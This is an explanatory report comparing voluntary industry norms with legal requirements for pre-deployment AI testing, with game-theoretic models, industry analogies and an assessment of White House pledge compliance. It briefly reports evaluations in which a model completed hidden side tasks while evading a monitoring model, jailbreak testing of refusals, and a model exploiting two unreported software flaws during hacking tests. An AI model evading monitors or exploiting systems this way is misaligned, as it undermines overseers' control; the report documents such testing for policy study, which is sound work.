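# Voluntary industry norms versus minimum legal floors for pre-deployment AI testing

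## What is pre-deployment testing, and what separates a norm from a legal floor?

Pre-deployment testing means checking an AI model, before release, for abilities that could cause serious harm and for weaknesses in the safeguards meant to contain them. Frontier developers, the small group of companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, began this testing before American law required it. Starting in September 2023, some of them published policies on what they would test, and many made promises about testing to governments, at the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, now attaches legal duties to part of the practice.

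Testing costs money and can delay a launch, so a company that skips it gains an advantage over rivals that test. This is why it matters whether testing is a norm or a legal floor. A norm is a practice that most companies follow and expect of one another, without legal force. A legal floor is the minimum that the law requires of every covered company, whatever its rivals do.

### What developers test for

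In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared the published policies of twelve companies. The dangers these policies covered most often were help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

Tests for biological and chemical weapons risk are meant to measure how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes both red-teaming and automated tests. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model do harm or break its rules in order to find weaknesses. Specialists developed catastrophic scenarios with a version of the model that had its safeguards removed, then rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading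 expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. The automated tests included two long virology tasks, on which the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. Anthropic counts any score above 0.80 on these tasks as notable.

Hacking tests are easier to score, because an attack on software either works or fails. GPT-6 Astra got full marks on a public set of known browser flaws, but some of them may have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). While working on these, the model found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

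Tests of whether a model can act without human control are the least settled. In one, the model tries to complete a hidden side task while a second model monitors it. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 escaped detection in 22% of attempts with extended reasoning off and 13.9% with it on. Anthropic also assesses whether a model could replace the company's researchers, relying mostly on the experience of staff who have used the model in their daily work.

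Safeguards need separate tests, in which testers write jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, and count how often the model still refuses. On OpenAI's set of hacking jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and its predecessor refused 59%. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers test a model's abilities first. If the model crosses a danger threshold, the developer adds safeguards, tests them, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

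### Who tests, and what they publish

Developers do most of the testing themselves. Third-party evaluators, which are testers outside the developer such as government institutes or independent laboratories, do the rest. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists outside testers including SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, and Irregular, which tested Astra's hacking ability. Another evaluator, METR, examined Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 for ten business days. It also used Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, as well as a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR said its work was not meant to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds.

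Governments also test AI models, and the United States does so through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, of 5 May 2026, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models still unreleased. Developers often give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements, so every major American frontier developer now takes part, as SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) noted, and all of them do so voluntarily. Britain's counterpart is the AI Security Institute (AISI). Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the institute's purpose as equipping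 governments with an empirical understanding of how safe these systems are.

How much an outside evaluator can learn about a model depends on their access to it. With black-box access, an evaluator sends the model questions and reads its answers. Grey-box access also lets them see some of the model's internal signals and retrain it on chosen data, and white-box access lets them examine the internals fully. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the end of 2025 most evaluators had only an ordinary user's access and depended on the companies' goodwill for anything more.

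The public learns most of what it knows about pre-deployment testing from two kinds of document, safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework is a developer's published statement of which risks it tests for, which results it counts as dangerous, and what it will do if it finds them. METR compared twelve frameworks and found that nine set thresholds for dangerous abilities and nine gave conditions for halting a release. A system card, also called a model card, is published with a particular model and describes its tests, results and safeguards.

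### One model, from the end of training to launch

A developer might finish training a model on 1 March and plan to launch it in mid-April. Six weeks is realistic, since Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026 and published the system card on 7 April.

The developer first decides whether a model needs full testing. Under an Anthropic policy, since replaced, that appears in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a model needed nothing further if it was not "notably more capable" than the last one fully tested. G42, a developer in Abu Dhabi, presumes its model is safe if it scores below another company's model that has already been found to fall short of the danger threshold. These rules save effort on minor updates, but they also let the developer decide which models count as minor, and outsiders have little to check that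 decision against.

In the first days of March, staff may begin using the model for their own work. Before allowing this with Mythos Preview, Anthropic reviewed the model's behaviour for 24 hours, the first time it had held such a review. OpenAI required Astra to pass alignment tests, which check whether a model stays within its instructions and permissions, before wider internal use. A developer without such checks can use its most capable model internally for weeks before finishing the main tests, and still truthfully call those tests pre-deployment.

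The main tests of ability run in mid-March. A low score may reflect a weak model or too little effort by the tester, because better prompts and tools can raise a model's performance considerably. The model may also still be changing. Anthropic disclosed that several of its biological results for Mythos 5.1 came from an earlier snapshot. A developer can also drop tests, sometimes for good reason. Anthropic did not run its older automated tests of AI research on Mythos 5.1 because recent models had already beaten the best human scores on many of them, and OpenAI retired two hacking tests that had become too easy. Both companies published the omission. If a company did not, only a reader of its earlier system cards might notice.

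Outside evaluators test the model next. If they receive it on 1 April, they have about two weeks. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that two outside groups had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. With three weeks or less, evaluators can usually find obvious problems but cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. Allowing more time delays the launch, however, and the version that evaluators receive a month before launch may differ from the one that customers get.

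If the imagined model crosses a threshold, the developer must build and test safeguards shortly before launch, and someone must decide whether they are enough. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate makes that decision and may accept whatever risk remains.

The system card comes last. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for better reporting, lists what can be missing from it: tests that the developer ran but never published, and results from a version other than the released one. Brundage and colleagues found that some cards mention outside evaluators without naming them, which prevents readers from asking those evaluators what they saw. Even a detailed card can contain errors. On 22 September 2026, 19 days after publication, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions because it had set up the original test wrongly.

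### Degrees of obligation

A company may be bound to do all this loosely or tightly. The table runs from the loosest arrangement to the tightest.

| Source of the obligation | Who can complain | What a breach costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unwritten practice | Anyone, but with no text to point to | Reputation |
| Public promise | Anyone who can quote it, above all the government that received it | Reputation and official goodwill; a lawsuit only if the promise misled customers or investors |
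| Safety framework that the company writes and may change | The same people, and the company's own staff | The same, unless the company amends the text first |
| Law that holds the company to its own framework | A public enforcer; in California, the attorney general | A civil penalty |
| Law that prescribes tests or outside testers | A public enforcer, who may have an outsider's findings as evidence | A penalty that the company cannot avoid by rewriting its framework |
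| Licence to release | Nobody needs to; the authority withholds approval | No lawful release |

Norms are in the upper half of the table. Promises and frameworks are more useful than bare custom because critics can quote them, but the company can still change the wording. In April 2026, Anthropic called its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of this kind, "our voluntary framework", two months after adopting a substantially new version. Most frameworks provide for their own revision, so this was not improper, but it can make it hard for outsiders to tell a broken commitment from a revised one.

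SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. The company still largely chooses what goes into it, so a developer that promises little has few obligations under its framework. Anthropic now has both a voluntary policy and a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and the European code, and tests the same model against both.

A law that requires outside checking takes away some of that choice. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) describes Illinois' SB 315 as requiring large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to independently audit their compliance with the section of the act that governs their frameworks. An annual audit differs from testing each model before release, so a developer could pass the audit and still rush its pre-release tests.

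Other industries already use licensing. American drug makers have needed approval before sale since a medicine called sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. Companies sometimes support such rules. According to Brundage and colleagues, aviation leaders championed the Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they believed that aircraft could not reach their commercial potential without federal safety rules. But a licence does not guarantee a real inspection. Brundage and colleagues blame the Boeing 737 MAX disasters partly on a system that let the manufacturer certify too much of its own work.

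### Run, reported, acted on

People who disagree about testing often conflate three separate questions: whether the developer ran the test, whether it reported the result, and whether the result affected the release.

Outsiders usually have to infer whether a company tested a model from whether it published results. A missing system card may mean that the company ran no tests, or that it ran them and published nothing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor commissioned, listed pre-deployment testing among the subjects on which the public lacks information and recommended a "trust but verify" approach.

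A developer that publishes a test result can still decide how much weight to give it. When Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could run a political influence campaign, the version without safeguards scored in the range that the company associates with its higher danger level for manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and used simulated people as targets. Those reasons are reasonable, but the company that gave them also wanted to release the model.

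Test results do sometimes change a launch. After deciding that Astra had reached its "Critical" level for hacking, OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release, strengthened the safeguards, and limited access to the most advanced hacking functions. OpenAI's framework required stronger safeguards at that level. Anthropic, by contrast, gave Mythos Preview only to a small number of partners because of its hacking test results, but said in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this. By that account, a general release would also have complied with the policy, and an enforcer who could only hold Anthropic to its own policy could not have objected.

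Legal duties can apply to any of the three questions. SB 53's launch rules cover reporting, requiring a developer to publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The European code also covers the release decision, since its signatories commit to going ahead only if they have judged the risks acceptable.

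## How can one company undo a norm that the others follow?

A testing norm lasts as long as each company finds it worth following while its rivals follow it too. When one company stops, following the norm becomes less worthwhile for the others, even if they value testing as much as before. A small numerical example shows how.

### An illustration with five developers

This example uses invented numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. Five developers each earn 100 from releasing a model, and testing costs each of them 10. A developer that skips testing launches sooner and takes 5 in business from every rival that still tests. Its untested release might also cause a serious accident, which would lose the whole industry customers and bring harsher rules. Each untested release costs every developer an expected 6 from this risk, including the one that released it.

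If all five developers test, each ends with 90. If all five skip testing, none wins business from the others and each bears the expected harm of five untested releases, which leaves it with 70. Every developer prefers the first outcome, yet each gains 24 by skipping, whatever the others do. When the other four test, a developer that skips saves 10, takes 20 in business and bears 6 in harm from its own release, so it ends with 114 instead of 90. When the other four skip, a developer ends with 46 if it tests and 70 if it also skips. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and with these payoffs a voluntary norm would never get started.

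Some norms do last, so the example should include a reason for developers to keep testing. Suppose a developer that skips testing loses 7 in reputation for each rival that still tests, because critics can compare it with those rivals. If four others test, the developer loses 28 and ends up 4 worse off overall by skipping, but if only three do, it loses 21 and ends up 3 better off.

If one of the five firms doesn't care about its reputation, it skips testing and gains the full 24. Each remaining firm then has three rivals that test instead of four, so a second firm skips and gains 3. The third gains 10 and the fourth gains 17. The last firm gains 24, because no rival that tests is left to make it look worse.

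| Developers already skipping | Payoff to each that tests | Payoff to each that skips, before reputation | Next firm's gain from skipping, after reputation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 90 | – | −4 |
| 1 | 79 | 114 | 3 |
| 2 | 68 | 103 | 10 |
| 3 | 57 | 92 | 17 |
| 4 | 46 | 81 | 24 |
| 5 | – | 70 | – |

The firm that stopped testing first also loses, falling from 90 to 70. If it had expected its rivals to follow, it would have kept testing, unless it cared more about the early profits than the later losses. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a picture of races to build artificial general intelligence, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race and so may not serve the racer's own interest.

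There is some experimental evidence that people follow a rival who takes the unsafe option. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants played a race in which the unsafe option was faster. They based their choices on what the opponent had just done, and those who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often. The participants had no customers, lawyers or worried staff, so the result is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size in a real industry.

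### How large a penalty would have to be

A firm that weighs only its own gains and losses will keep testing if

p × F + L > G

where p is the chance of a penalty, F is the size of the penalty, L is everything else the firm would lose by skipping, and G is what it would gain. In the illustration G is 24. Once the indifferent firm has skipped, each of the others has an L of 21, so an expected penalty just above 3 keeps them testing. The indifferent firm has an L of zero, and stopping it takes an expected penalty of more than 24.

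Those are expected penalties, and the actual ones must be larger if enforcement is uncertain. If a firm that skips testing has a one-in-ten chance of paying, the penalty must exceed 30 to stop skipping from spreading and 240 to stop the first firm from skipping, which is more than twice what a release earns. If a statute caps the penalty F, as SB 53 does, only a higher probability p of paying it can make up the difference.

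A small penalty can therefore preserve the norm even if it doesn't stop the defector. With an expected penalty of 4, the indifferent firm still skips testing and ends up with 110, while the four firms that keep testing end up with 79 each. This is unfair to the four, and one untested model still reaches the public, but that may be much better than five untested models.

The small penalty also depends on there being only one indifferent firm. If there are two, each of the other three firms has only two rivals that test, and keeping them testing takes an expected penalty above 10. If there are three, it takes one above 17. Once all five firms have stopped, none has a reputation to recover by testing alone, and only an expected penalty above 24 would make a firm resume. A penalty large enough to preserve the norm may therefore be far too small to restore it.

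### What the published models add

In the illustration, a firm either tests or doesn't. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets each team choose how careful to be. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each loser, where e measures the enmity between teams. When μ is high, capability decides the race more than cutting corners does.

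If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, each chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), or full safety if that comes to 1 or more. A team that slightly lowers its safety is more likely to win, and the added risk of disaster matters only when it would have won anyway, which with n equal teams is one case in n. Each team therefore has less to lose by being careless when there are more competitors. If μ = 2 and e = 1, where e = 1 means that a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, two teams would choose full safety, but five would each choose 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

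Information about capabilities makes this worse. With two teams and the same values, the formulas in the paper give a disaster risk of zero when neither team knows any capabilities, one in three when each knows only its own, and about 42% when both know both. A team that can see a rival close behind has reason to cut corners. More recent work by Fudenberg and Koh points partly the other way. In the two-firm model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), hidden capabilities make it harder for rivals to sustain a slower pace. System cards complicate matters because rivals who read them to learn how carefully a developer tested a model also learn how capable the model is.

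Armstrong and colleagues analyse a single race, with no later round in which a team could be held accountable for what it did. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, are more hopeful in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), partly because companies interact repeatedly. They argue that this lets companies build trust early and retaliate later, so one-shot games make cooperation look harder than it is. They acknowledge that their argument applies to races with at least a moderate first-mover advantage, and that in many markets later entrants do better.

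Their central claim is that a company's decision depends on how likely it thinks the others are to cooperate, as well as on the payoffs. It should cooperate if

p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d

where p is now its confidence that the other side will cooperate. The payoffs are a for mutual cooperation, b for cooperating alone, c for defecting alone and d for mutual defection. From this they derive five things that help: more trust, a larger shared gain from cooperating, a smaller loss from cooperating alone, a smaller gain from defecting alone, and a worse outcome when everyone defects.

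The formula reveals a weakness in the illustrated norm that is hard to see in the payoff table. Suppose a firm that cares about its reputation expects its four rivals either all to test or all to skip. Its payoff is 90 if everyone tests, 46 if it alone tests, 86 if it alone skips and 70 if everyone skips, so it should test only if it is more than 86% sure that the others will. An expected penalty of 10 for skipping would lower that threshold to 50%. A law can therefore help a norm by making each company less dependent on guesses about its rivals, even if the penalty is too small to deter the worst of them. Because each firm's decision depends on what it expects the others to do, a rumour that a rival has stopped testing could do much the same damage as the rival actually stopping.

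Companies may also not know what counts as abandoning the norm. Askell and colleagues point out that agreements to develop AI responsibly can lack a clear line between keeping and breaking them, and that a company might underinvest in safety without meaning to. For example, if a developer cuts outside testing from three weeks to one, it is arguably unclear whether it has broken the norm.

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, are the most sceptical of general penalties. They start from a model in *To regulate or not* (2019), in which two developers race for a large prize. Taking precautions costs money, and skipping them makes a developer faster. A developer that skips every precaution risks a disaster that wipes out all its gains. Developers across a population copy the strategies that succeed.

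Suppose that skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast. If the chance of disaster is above about 78%, developers take precautions without any outside pressure. Between 33% and 78%, they would be better off if all of them took precautions, but imitation leads them to skip. Below 33%, developers as a group are better off skipping. A rule that punishes every developer who skips precautions therefore helps in the middle range but does harm below 33%, and regulators may not know which range they are in.

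Han and colleagues propose letting developers choose whether to sign a commitment, and punishing only those who sign and then break it. In their simulations, this approach removed much of the unsafe behaviour in the middle range without restricting low-risk innovation. It worked whether the punishment came from the other signatory or from an outside institution. When punishment was weak, some developers signed and cheated.

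Two assumptions in this analysis matter a great deal for AI testing. The first is that a disaster ruins only the developer that took the risk. A one-in-three chance of losing one's own profits may be a reasonable gamble for a 50% gain in speed, but few people would accept those odds if the disaster were a model helping someone build a biological weapon. If outsiders bear the harm, skipping precautions is good for society in a narrower range of cases, and over-regulation is less of a worry.

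The second assumption concerns companies that never sign. Nobody punishes them, but in the middle range signatories keep them in check by dropping precautions when they face a non-signatory, which leaves it no slower, safer rival to exploit. In AI, responsible developers would then protect the norm by being ready to abandon their own tests, which is what the norm was meant to prevent. If they kept testing anyway, as four of the firms in the illustration do under a small penalty, the non-signatory would keep its advantage. The main difference with a legal floor is that a company cannot escape it by declining to sign.

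### Do customers, insurers, courts and staff already punish skipping?

One could object that no company is indifferent, because an unsafe product can lose customers, raise insurance premiums, bring lawsuits and drive away good staff. L includes all of these losses, and if it is large enough for every developer, the norm can hold without a law.

Customers alone could deter companies from skipping testing, if they knew which ones did. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), an unsafe developer may be found out, after which nobody adopts its product and it earns nothing from the market. If the same happened in the illustration, where the only company to skip testing takes in 120, a chance of exposure above one in five would deter even the firm with no other concern for its reputation.

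Customers have trouble telling whether an AI system is safe. Askell and colleagues compare AI to aviation software, which passengers cannot inspect. Customers can wait and judge by failures, but that is a poor method when a failure might be catastrophic. Many customers also have little reason to check. Someone who buys a model to write code gains nothing directly when it refuses to help a stranger with a virus.

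Courts face a related problem, because they impose liability only after the harm and cannot collect more than the company has. Askell and colleagues note that a company whose losses stop at bankruptcy may give too little weight to the very worst outcomes, and that an insurer could not cover a large enough disaster. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in online sources, are also too diffuse to attribute to one developer.

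Staff are a more promising check, since they know which tests the company ran. Askell and colleagues say that technology workers have shown that they care a lot about what their employers build, and warn that treating companies as pure profit-seekers can lead them to behave that way. But staff pressure varies between companies, and in the illustration the norm fails at the firm where that pressure is weakest, even if it is strong at the other four.

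The objection is correct that these pressures reduce the penalty a law would need, but they reduce it least for the firm most likely to skip testing first. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also gain from speed, have not raced to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, industry self-regulation, liability and market forces together make unsafe products expensive, so the pharmaceutical industry does not show that market forces are enough on their own.

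### Chemical makers: a code without sanctions

The American chemical industry tried a voluntary code on a large scale. A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and polls showed that the public blamed chemical companies in general. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. It contained ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets. Companies also assessed their own progress in an annual report that the chief executive signed.

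King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, checked whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file with the government, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

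Members improved no faster than non-members. In the simpler models they improved more slowly, by about a ninth of a standard deviation a year at the firm level, but the difference was not statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. The study is therefore good evidence that the programme didn't speed up members' improvement, but only weak evidence that it slowed it. The companies that joined also tended to be dirtier than their peers to begin with.

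Toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half across the industry as a whole. After 1990, however, improvement sped up mostly among companies outside the programme. King and Lenox suggest that critics may have turned their attention to the non-members. They mention other possible explanations, including that members looked dirtier at the start because they reported their emissions more carefully.

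In the illustration everyone can see who skips testing, but under Responsible Care a company could adopt the code on paper, do little, and look the same from outside as one that did a lot. If nobody can tell who skips, the reputational loss of 7 falls to zero. By the time of the study the association had expelled nobody for failing to meet the code, and one of its board members described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

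The industry responded to the research by saying it had since replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). King later argued in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and that they often have third parties check compliance.

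### DNA suppliers: rivals outside the agreement

Companies that make DNA to order have a norm closer to pre-deployment testing. A supplier compares each order with known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it investigates the customer before deciding whether to make the sequence. In 2006 a reporter for the *Guardian* had a piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a London flat. Three years later five large suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common screening procedure. The consortium had 23 members when EBRC, a group of engineering biologists, published *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). To join, a company had to demonstrate its screening, but nobody was required to retest it afterwards.

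The more obvious gap is outside the consortium. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on biological as well as nuclear risks, has estimated that members hold about 80% of the market, so roughly one order in five probably goes unscreened. This figure is rough because it assumes that no non-members screen, and some may well do so.

Those outsiders can undercut the members. Jason Gammack runs Ansa Biotechnologies, which makes synthetic DNA. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* (2026), he says that screening costs money, delays some orders and sometimes means turning a customer away, while a supplier that skips it may win the order. This advantage may be growing. *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*, from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, explains that as DNA gets cheaper to make, screening takes up a larger share of a supplier's costs.

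Even so, the consortium has not collapsed. It grew for years with non-members in the market, whereas in the illustration a single defector is enough to lower everyone's standards. The most likely reason is that screening still costs a large supplier little compared with the damage from having sold someone a pathogen, though nobody seems to have measured this. The evidence of undercutting is also thin. It comes mainly from advocates and suppliers who want a law, and a law would burden those suppliers less than their cheaper competitors.

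Legal backing for screening has come piecemeal. NSCEB's *Gene Synthesis Screening* (2024), a paper from a US commission on biotechnology, says that as of April 2024 the federal guidance and the consortium's guidance were both voluntary, and no law specified what a supplier must do about a worrying order. ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says that suppliers of federally funded researchers must now screen to comply with an executive order of May 2025. This uses federal funding to make skipping screening more expensive, but it doesn't reach suppliers with no federally funded customers.

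Gammack wants Congress to cover every company, and supports a 2026 federal bill that would require screening of both orders and customers. He says a rule without audits or consequences would be no better than the present guidance. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) finds industry support for binding requirements but lists regulatory capture, in which companies bend the rules to their own advantage, as one risk. ARI thinks that risk is small because the market is competitive and cheap screening tools exist.

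### Nuclear operators: peer pressure with a regulator behind it

The strongest case for self-regulation comes from American nuclear power. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the standard history, describes INPO as a surprising success. The title refers to the utilities' incentive to cooperate, since an accident at a badly run plant could ruin the owners of well-run ones.

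The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for oil companies. At that time, a team of about 20 people inspected each of 66 sites every two years, and the process took five to six weeks. INPO then graded the site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, its president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 utilities and read out every grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it on the spot.

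Two outside organizations gave utilities reason to care about these grades. The industry's mutual insurer charged lower premiums to plants with better grades and required each utility to belong to INPO or show that it had equivalent oversight. No utility had ever left INPO. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, could close a plant. King and Lenox quote Rees's phrase for the NRC's role, a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". From 1984 INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep on the job, and the owner's response did not satisfy them. The NRC eventually ordered a shutdown, an industry panel convened by INPO condemned the owner's plan for restarting, and several top executives lost their jobs.

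INPO's own effect on safety is hard to establish. The oil spill commission credits it with contributing to large improvements, including fewer emergency shutdowns and a sixfold fall in a measure of radiation exposure since the 1980s. But every utility belonged, so unlike in the chemical industry, there are no non-members to compare them with, and the NRC regulated the same plants throughout. Critics doubted that the NRC was doing its share. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group POGO, took its title from an NRC official's 1987 complaint that the agency had left the industry to regulate itself.

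The oil spill commission concluded that self-policing can supplement a regulator but cannot replace one. It cited as a warning a voluntary 2004 programme in which the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks. The agency's chairman ended the programme in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed".

Peer pressure also had much less to overcome among INPO's nuclear utilities than it has among frontier AI developers. *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis 2015), by a former head of INPO, lists reasons other industries have found INPO hard to copy. Utilities served separate regions and competed little, they used nearly identical technology, and they had no trade secrets to protect from a visiting inspector. With so little competition, a skipper in the illustration would no longer take 5 from each testing rival. The gain from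 skipping would then fall from 24 to 4, and the disapproval of a single rival, at 7, would outweigh it. Frontier developers, by contrast, sell similar products to the same customers and guard their methods closely.

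## Were the White House and Seoul pledges kept?

Neither the White House pledge of 2023 nor the Seoul pledge of 2024 came with inspections or penalties, so both look more like the chemical makers' code than the nuclear operators' peer reviews. The largest American developers can point to public evidence that they did most of what they promised, but many other signatories can't. Of the twenty companies that eventually signed the Seoul pledge, eight had not published a full safety framework by December 2025, ten months after the deadline.

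### What companies promised the White House

President Biden announced the first pledge on 21 July 2023. "These commitments are real, and they're concrete," he said (White House, *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Seven companies had signed: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more followed on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple signed in July 2024, bringing the total to 16.

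The July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments. The companies promised to red-team their models, share information about risks with governments and one another, protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on what their models can and can't do, research risks to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as climate change.

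Under the first commitment, signatories promised internal and external red-teaming, with independent experts, for every major public release of a covered model. They agreed to give "significant attention" to five subjects: help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons; hacking; what a model can do when connected to tools and physical systems; whether it can copy itself; and harms to society such as bias. Under the sixth commitment, each major release should come with a report on the safety evaluations and adversarial testing results.

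The testing commitment sets no minimum amount of testing and no rule for what to do when a model does badly. A company could find that its model helps people make weapons, report this and release the model anyway without breaking the commitment. According to the preamble, companies have a duty to make products safe before introducing them to the public, but the testing commitment does not explicitly require testing before release.

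The July pledge also covered only models more powerful than the "current industry frontier", with examples including GPT-4 and Claude 2. If "current" refers to the date of each release, a developer whose models always slightly trailed the leader's would never have had to test anything. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead covers any model more powerful than the company's own best, which brings in the trailing developers. It still leaves out a cheaper model that is slightly less powerful than its maker's flagship, regardless of its capabilities.

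The new scope also brought in companies with much weaker models, which is probably why the White House softened the list of risks. Signatories now had to attend to the five risks only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". It is unclear from the September text whether the first seven companies had moved to the new wording.

The White House did not expect either version to last. In September it called the pledge "an important bridge to government action" (*Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). The companies intended to keep their commitments until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force.

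### Scoring the sixteen signatories

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough check on the White House pledge in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage from the text, and applied them to all 16 companies. A company got a point if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. They searched by hand and with an AI search tool, and excluded leaks, journalism, outside analysis and anything that appeared after 31 December 2024.

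Two of the researchers separately made all 480 judgements and agreed on 363 (75.6%). The whole team settled the other 117 by discussion, or about seven of the average company's 30 points. The agreement rate is decent, since two people guessing would agree about half the time, but it leaves room for doubt about individual scores. A two-point gap, like the one between Microsoft and Meta, therefore doesn't mean much, but the 21-point gap between the top and bottom companies does.

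OpenAI scored highest with 25 points, or 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple scored lowest with four points, or 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average score was 53.3%.

These figures come from the full version of the paper, revised in September 2025. Other versions and passages differ slightly. The abstract of the shorter conference paper by Wang and colleagues, for example, gives the average as 54%. The largest discrepancy is in the average for model weight security, which is 17% in the full version's abstract and 22.9% in its body. The difference equals the three points that Palantir receives in the detailed score table. The text still lists Palantir among the companies with no points for weight security, so the researchers seem to have revised the scores without updating every passage. The table agrees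 with both the 53.3% and the 22.9%, so those are the better figures to use.

Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and those that signed in September averaged 44.6%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other companies. The two comparisons overlap heavily because the Forum's six members at the time were all the July signatories except Inflection. Inflection scored 36.7%, below the September group's average, so signing early doesn't seem to explain the higher scores.

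Wang and colleagues also credited Forum members with sharing information about risks because they belonged to the Forum. This was worth up to two points, or about 7 percentage points of a 34-percentage-point gap. The Forum may have improved its members' conduct, but a simpler explanation for the rest of the gap is that its members are large developers with the staff to run tests and a reputation to protect.

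The overall average somewhat overstates how well companies kept their commitments. They scored highest on labelling AI-generated sound and images, at 92.2%, but half of them made no such models and automatically received all four points, as many as Apple earned in total. Without this commitment, the average across all companies falls to about 47%.

### The results on testing

Red-teaming was one of the weaker commitments, averaging 35%. The table shows the three red-teaming indicators and the two on publishing the results.

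| Evidence that the company... | Companies credited | Number of 16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
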